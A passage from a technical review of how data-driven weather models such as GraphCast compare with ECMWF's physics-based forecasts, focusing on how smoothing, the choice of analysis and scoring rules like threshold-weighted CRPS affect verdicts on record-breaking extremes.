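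The two analyses also differ in sharpness. Rasp and colleagues found that HRES generally has more small-scale energy than ERA5, probably because its grid is finer. Lam and colleagues found similar differences between ERA5 and the HRES starting states, which they used as the truth for HRES. HRES was therefore scored against a more detailed target than GraphCast was, which Lam and colleagues call an important caveat to their conclusions. Most of the extra detail is at short wavelengths, so it should matter little for Z500 or on the 1.5° grid.

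Using the operational analysis for every model has the opposite drawback. ECMWF produces it with the same forecasting system as HRES, so the two share some errors, and Biegert and colleagues think this slightly favours HRES. *WP-MIP* reduces the problem by checking every forecast against analyses from five centres and giving each analysis equal weight.

*WP-MIP* also separates the quality of a model from the quality of its starting state. The participating centres each forecast 122 dates in 2024, once from their own analyses and once from ECMWF's. All the physics-based models did better with ECMWF's analyses, and the German model's RMSE for 500 hPa temperature became indistinguishable from ECMWF's. The Canadian and US data-driven models also improved at days three to seven. But both had been trained on ERA5 and ECMWF analyses, so the improvement may have come from starting with data similar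 to their training data as well as from a more accurate starting state.

### Errors at each spatial scale

Seegebrecht and colleagues compare models separately at each scale, using the split by Bonavita and Geer into information error and noise error. At wavenumber k, the two parts are

$$\mathrm{IE}=\sqrt{P_o}\,\left|1-C\,R\right|,\qquad \mathrm{NE}=R\sqrt{P_o\,(1-C^2)}$$

and their squares add up to the MSE at that scale.

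In the earlier example, removing unpredictable small features from a forecast improved both its MSE and its ACC. The errors at each scale, in units of the real amplitude there, show where the gain comes from:

| Forecast | Large scales: IE | Large scales: NE | Small scales: IE | Small scales: NE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.66 | 1 | 1 |
| Small features removed | 0.25 | 0.66 | 1 | 0 |

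The only change is that small-scale noise disappears. A model that predicted the large systems better would have lower errors in the first two columns.

Seegebrecht et al. test the method partly on forecasts from *WP-MIP*. In a related study, Seegebrecht et al. examine whether a model's apparent skill depends on how closely the evaluation score resembles its training loss. Their comparison of accuracy and activity at each scale would be especially useful for models trained on different losses. Neither method can detect smoothing within a single scale, where averaging the possible positions of a feature still reduces noise and raises coherence.

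Lam and colleagues had already compared the total error of GraphCast and HRES at each scale. From day two onwards, GraphCast had the lower error at every scale for most variables, though not for 2 m temperature. Its lower error at the largest scales is the best evidence that it predicts better, because those scales are so predictable in the first several days that damping them reduces the error by almost nothing.

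At lead times of 12 to 24 hours, HRES had lower error than GraphCast at scales between about 200 and 2,000 km for several variables, including Z500 and T850. Biegert and colleagues' results for day one are consistent with this. A low overall RMSE can hide GraphCast's weakness at these scales. For 12-hour forecasts of temperature and eastward wind at 500 hPa, GraphCast did better on the full quarter-degree grid, but HRES did better when Lam and colleagues removed the finest scales from both the forecasts and the analyses.

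### How much of the lead remains

GraphCast's medium-range lead is best supported for large-scale pressure patterns. For Z500, the lead remains after blurring and also appears in the information error. For sea-level pressure, GraphCast leads in potential CRPS whichever analysis is used as the truth. The Z500 lead shrinks to a tie only with the lagged ensembles, which put smooth models at a disadvantage. The part of GraphCast's advantage due to smoothing grows with lead time and differs between variables, so no single percentage describes it.

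When forecasts are compared on equal terms, RMSE leads shrink most at long range. In *WP-MIP*, the China Meteorological Administration's model had the lowest RMSE for temperature at 500 hPa after day seven. By day ten, its winds had lost energy even at wavelengths of about 8,000 km, probably because its training included forecasts out to ten days. The German data-driven model, which was trained only on three-hour steps, kept the most energy, but its errors grew faster. The RMSE ranking of these models at day ten largely reflects how much they smooth their forecasts.

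Hybrid models give a rough idea of how much detail raises RMSE. The Canadian and British hybrids follow a data-driven forecast at scales above 2,000 to 2,500 km and use a physics-based model for smaller scales. For temperature at 500 hPa, their RMSE was 0.1 to 0.2 K higher than that of the data-driven forecasts they followed, and about the same as that of ECMWF's physics-based model. *WP-MIP* attributes the increase to the added variability. Some of the increase could also come from a loss of skill, because the data-driven models may predict systems of 500 to 2,000 km better than the physics-based models that replace them at those scales.

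The comparison for 2 m temperature remains unresolved. GraphCast beats HRES in potential CRPS when both start from the operational analysis, but when they start from different analyses, the ranking depends on which analysis is used as the reference. Blurring filters work poorly for this variable, and HRES does better at some scales. Verifying against weather stations would remove the dependence on an analysis, but not the effect of smoothing.

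Results for the first day are also uncertain, since GraphCast leads HRES at the surface in one comparison and trails it slightly in another. Each comparison covers a year or less. In *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) warn that such short periods limit what any evaluation can establish. They also call for guidance on how to account for smoothing in verification, so that studies handle it consistently.

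## Smoothing and the evaluation of extreme weather

Record-breaking heat is too rare to have much effect on a global RMSE. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, counted 162,751 heat records over land in 2020, or about one in 1,100 temperatures in their data. If a model had an RMSE of 2 K overall and 3 K on the records, raising its RMSE on the records to 5 K would increase the overall figure by less than 0.2%. *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) warns that evaluations with only a few measures can hide rare but systematic errors.

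Smoothing lowers the peaks, which makes a model likely to miss record temperatures. Suppose tomorrow's possible temperatures follow a bell curve with a mean of 36 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the record is 38 °C. The chance of a new record is 16%, but the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, 36 °C. A model that forecasts the mean of such a curve predicts a record only when the chance is above 50%, so it predicts far fewer records than occur. A single realistic run can predict the right number of records, but it will often put them in the wrong place or on the wrong day.

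### The test on record-breaking events

Zhang and colleagues tested whether data-driven models can forecast weather more extreme than anything in their training data. Using ERA5 for 1979 to 2017, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed for each grid cell and calendar month. Any later value beyond these limits counts as a record, so an unusually mild January day can be a heat record. Because they did not update the limits after 2017, and one heatwave can produce records in many neighbouring cells, there are far fewer independent events than records.

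One comparison of HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi covered land outside Antarctica. On all the data for 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had a lower RMSE than HRES for 2 m temperature at most lead times, and all three data-driven models did better than HRES for wind. On record-breaking heat, cold and wind alone, HRES had the lowest RMSE at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and smaller after day five. The pattern was the same in 2018.

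The plots that Zhang and colleagues presented in May 2026 show roughly how large the errors are across all models and lead times up to ten days.

| Cases in 2020 | Number of records | Approximate range of RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| All temperatures | | 1 to 4 K |
| Heat records | 162,751 | 1 to 8 K |
| Cold records | 32,991 | 2 to 10 K |
| All wind speeds | | 0.6 to 1.8 m/s |
| Wind records | 53,345 | 1 to 7 m/s |

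In two-day forecasts, the errors of the data-driven models grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES had a nearly constant error for cold records and only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind records. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the data-driven models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

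An error that grows with the severity of the heat does not prove that a model's forecasts are capped. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that selecting extreme outcomes makes even a well-calibrated forecast look too low. Extreme weather is partly the result of chance, which no forecast can predict. If the forecast is the conditional mean and its correlation with the outcome is r, it falls short of the observed anomaly by an average of 1 − r² times that anomaly. With a correlation of 0.95, each extra degree of heat adds only 0.1 °C to the shortfall, while a hard cap would add a full degree. In two-day heat forecasts, the plotted bias reaches about −5 K for records broken by 6 K. That seems too steep for chance alone, so the data-driven models probably have a further weakness.

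### Mixed results for milder extremes

An earlier comparison was more favourable to the data-driven models. Olivetti and Messori (2024), in *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?*, calculated RMSE on the most extreme 5% and 1% of temperatures and wind speeds in 2020. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES all started from ECMWF's operational analysis, and their forecasts were compared with ERA5.

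For the most extreme 5% worldwide, GraphCast had a significantly lower RMSE than HRES for cold, heat and wind at most lead times. Pangu-Weather was significantly better than HRES only for heat at one to three days, and did worse for heat and wind at longer lead times. Regionally, GraphCast did better in the tropics, but HRES beat both data-driven models for heat in North America and East Asia.

The global result is weak evidence about unusual weather because Olivetti and Messori applied one threshold to the whole globe, and many of the world's hottest temperatures occur where such heat is normal. They also set a separate threshold at each grid point, which is closer to what people mean by extreme weather, but this left only 36 cases per point and few significant differences.

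Both data-driven models underestimated hot and windy extremes, and more so at longer lead times. In five-day forecasts for North America, their highest temperatures were about 2 K too low. Olivetti and Messori attribute the growing underestimation to blurring.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Both studies selected cases by the weather that was observed, which rewards exaggerated forecasts. Suppose each summer day in a town has a 10% chance of reaching 40 °C and otherwise reaches 30 °C, and nobody can tell in advance which days will be hot. One forecaster always predicts the mean, 31 °C, and another always predicts 40 °C.

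| Forecast | MSE on all days | MSE on the hot days |
|---|---|---|
| 31 °C | 9 | 81 |
| 40 °C | 90 | 0 |

The second forecaster has a perfect score on the hot days without knowing anything about when they will occur. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, named the problem and showed it in a simulation of 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster reported the true mean each time, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to it. The extremist's MSE was 6.96 against 0.67 on all cases, but 1.61 against 2.12 on the highest 5%. In general, squared error on outcomes above a threshold t favours a forecast of

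$$x=E[Y\mid Y>t]$$

which always predicts an extreme, however unlikely one is.

Zhang and colleagues recognised this problem and ran further tests. One measured precision, the share of forecast records that occurred, and recall, the share of actual records that the model forecast. They raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts by a multiple of their standard deviation, which trades one measure against the other. HRES had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall.

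This test penalises false alarms, but it used ERA5 as the truth for GraphCast and ECMWF's operational analysis for HRES. The operational analysis had 338,235 wind records in 2020, more than six times as many as ERA5. It also had more than three times as many cold records as ERA5. High precision is easier to achieve when records are more common, so the comparison favoured HRES for wind and cold. The two analyses had similar numbers of heat records, which makes the result for heat more reliable.

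HRES again had the lower error in a test that included only cases in which both it and the operational version of GraphCast forecast a record. This is better evidence that GraphCast has a weakness beyond smoothing, because a true conditional mean would have the lowest expected squared error in any set of cases selected by the forecasts. However, the test covered far fewer cases, and the operational analysis used as the truth shares some errors with HRES.

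### A probabilistic score for extremes

The threshold-weighted CRPS evaluates forecasts of extremes without discarding the cases in which no extreme occurred. It is the ordinary CRPS restricted to values above a threshold t:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}_t(F,y)=\int_t^{\infty}\left(F(z)-\mathbb{1}\{z\ge y\}\right)^2dz$$

With the threshold set at 12 °C, the earlier ensemble of 10, 12 and 17 °C scores 0.56 °C if the temperature turns out to be 11 °C, a penalty for giving a one-in-three chance to a high temperature that did not occur. It scores 2.22 °C if the temperature reaches 17 °C. An ensemble with no members above 12 °C would score 0 in the first case and 5 °C in the second. If these are the only possible outcomes, the ensemble that includes 17 °C has the better expected score whenever the true chance of 17 °C is above one in six. Because this score is proper, like the ordinary CRPS, a forecaster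 cannot improve the expected score by exaggerating the chance of high temperatures.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* applies this score to deterministic forecasts after the same recalibration that potential CRPS uses. The comparison covered sea-level pressure, 2 m temperature, 10 m wind speed and daily precipitation in 2020. It used 702 forecasts at each of 29,040 grid points, or about 20 million pairs of forecasts and outcomes for each variable and lead time.

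GraphCast and FuXi had the most informative forecasts in most settings, and the ranking changed little as the threshold rose. For values beyond the monthly records, GraphCast scored better than HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time. But the individual differences were often small. For the top 1% of historical values, no model was significantly better than all the others in about 97% of combinations of grid point, variable and lead time.

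This comparison used ERA5 as the truth, which helps models that start from it. When all the models started from the operational analysis, which also served as the truth, GraphCast still generally beat HRES on records, while Pangu-Weather did so mainly for low pressure and strong wind. But the developers had fine-tuned this version of GraphCast on data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year. The fine-tuning may have given GraphCast an advantage both in this test and in the comparison by Olivetti and Messori.

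Records are also so rare that the recalibration can fit them too closely. The 2020 data contain 28,490 monthly heat records at about a third of the grid points, or only about three at each of those points. If a model's highest forecasts relative to the record happened to fall on those three occasions, the recalibration could reproduce the outcomes almost exactly.

### Why both findings can be right

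Zhang and colleagues scored the forecast value itself, while threshold-weighted potential CRPS measures the information that remains after recalibration. A smooth model can therefore do worse on their test but better on the threshold-weighted score. The table compares a sharp model with a smooth one, assuming that all quantities are normally distributed and the weather has a standard deviation of 1. The last column shows the smooth model after multiplying its anomalies by 1/0.85 to give them a realistic amplitude.

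| | Sharp model | Smooth model | Smooth model, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the outcome | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| RMSE, all cases | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Average forecast when the outcome is 3 | 2.40 | 2.17 | 2.55 |
| RMSE when the outcome is 3 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Potential CRPS | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The smooth model has the better pattern but the larger error when the outcome is extreme. It also predicts values above 3 only about 15% as often as they occur. Rescaling corrects both problems without adding information.

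Biegert and colleagues, who include the record study's first author, found a similar reversal when they compared forecasts for 2022. HRES generally had the lowest squared error on observed records over land, but it no longer consistently beat the data-driven models under threshold-weighted potential CRPS. The next table, which combines all lead times, shows why.

| Model | Heat records missed | Heat-record forecasts that were false alarms | Heat records forecast per record observed | Wind records forecast per record observed |
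|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 0.99 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 0.18 |

HRES correctly forecast more heat records, but nearly two thirds of its record forecasts were wrong. A score that ignores false alarms rewards only the extra hits. Biegert and colleagues also measured separately how well each model distinguished extreme cases and how well it was calibrated. The models distinguished extreme cases similarly well, except for Pangu-Weather, which was consistently the least informative. Most of the differences between models came from calibration.

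The comparison also included a threshold-weighted squared error, under which HRES did much worse than the data-driven models at longer lead times. This score has the opposite bias. If the record is 40 °C, a forecast of 38 °C receives a penalty of 4 points when the temperature reaches 42 °C, while a forecast of 42 °C receives a penalty of 12 when the temperature reaches only 38 °C. The penalty for the false alarm is three times as large because the score still favours the conditional mean. The score would be a poor choice for a heat warning service if missing a heatwave leads to deaths and a false alarm only wastes money.

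Even the result on observed records depends on the area evaluated. When Biegert and colleagues included the oceans and Antarctica, Aurora had a lower squared error than HRES on heat records at every lead time. HRES forecast 64% too few heat records over this larger area, whereas over land it forecast 52% too many.

Smoothing cannot fully explain HRES's lead on land, however. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that comparing a single physical run with an estimate of the mean confuses the type of forecast with its quality. But if both forecasts were perfect and used the same information, the mean would have the lower expected squared error even on records, because the single run's random departures from the mean are unrelated to the outcome and bring it no closer to the extreme on average.

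In the bell-curve example, an ordinary member of a perfect ensemble whose mean is the smooth forecast would have a correlation of 0.72. When the outcome is 3, its RMSE would be 1.08, worse than the smooth model's 0.95. The sharp model does better because its correlation is 0.80. HRES likewise starts from a better estimate than an ordinary member, which helps most in the first few days, when its lead on records was largest.

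Wessel and colleagues found that HRES forecast a higher temperature than the mean of ECMWF's ensemble for more than 80% of heat records in 2022. An ordinary ensemble member would be above the mean only about half the time. HRES ran on a finer grid than the ensemble that year, and the analysis used as the truth had the same fine detail, which probably explains part of the difference.

### Recalibrating forecasts of unprecedented weather

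Potential CRPS fits its recalibration to the same outcomes it then scores, but a forecaster can fit only to past cases. The isotonic method assigns probability only to values that occurred in the data used to fit it. If those data come from the period that defines the record, every model's recalibrated forecast assigns zero probability to a new record. If the record is 40 °C and the temperature reaches 43 °C, the threshold-weighted CRPS is 3 °C for every model, however informative the original forecasts were.

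*Towards Fair Comparisons* tests this problem by fitting recalibration to forecasts for 2018 and 2019 and applying it to those for 2020. For the top and bottom 1% of historical values, the ranking of Pangu-Weather and HRES stayed largely the same. But both models scored much worse than when recalibration was fitted to the 2020 data, with scores about six times as high for sea-level pressure at day one. On records, the two models had identical scores, so the information advantage measured by potential CRPS gave no benefit with this method.

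A method that assumes a shape for the distribution can give unprecedented values some probability. Wessel and colleagues applied one to ECMWF's ensemble, replacing its members with a bell curve whose centre and width depend on the ensemble's mean and spread. They fitted the method to data from 2018 and 2019 and tested it on heat over land in 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, it lowered the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the forecast probabilities, by 14% for record heat. The original ensemble predicted too few records, but the recalibrated one predicted about 39% too many, so a bell curve that works for ordinary temperatures can be wrong for the most extreme ones.

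Recalibration also depends on the model ranking extreme cases correctly. If a model forecasts 41 °C before a day of 42 °C and 42 °C before a day of 45 °C, a forecaster with enough similar cases could learn to correct it. If it forecasts 41 °C both times, recalibration cannot recover the difference between the two days. Even when the ranking is correct, unprecedented events provide almost no past cases from which to learn the correction.

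Ensembles of data-driven forecasts avoid some of this difficulty because they give probabilities directly. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with record-breaking events, since they learn from the same historical data. In a KIT press release (2026), their co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded that physics-based models remain indispensable for the most extreme events. Wessel and colleagues found evidence against this view for heat. They tested operational versions of GenCast and FGN against ECMWF's ensemble, using the operational analysis as the truth.

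| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score for heat records at three days | Heat records above every member, at half a day to five days |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's ensemble | Reference | 39% to 45% |
| ECMWF's ensemble, recalibrated | 14% | 9% to 16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11% to 21% |
| FGN | 24% | 9% to 17% |

The choice of analysis matters more for records than for average errors. In 2022, ERA5 had 622,799 heat records and the operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. With ERA5 as the truth, the two data-driven ensembles lost much of their advantage, and ECMWF's ensemble had a better Brier score for records at three days.

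Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The improvement in Brier score for records at a lead time of three days was 10% for FGN and 7% for GenCast, less than half the improvement measured against the operational analysis. Between 50% and 52% of the station records were above every member of the data-driven ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for ECMWF's ensemble.
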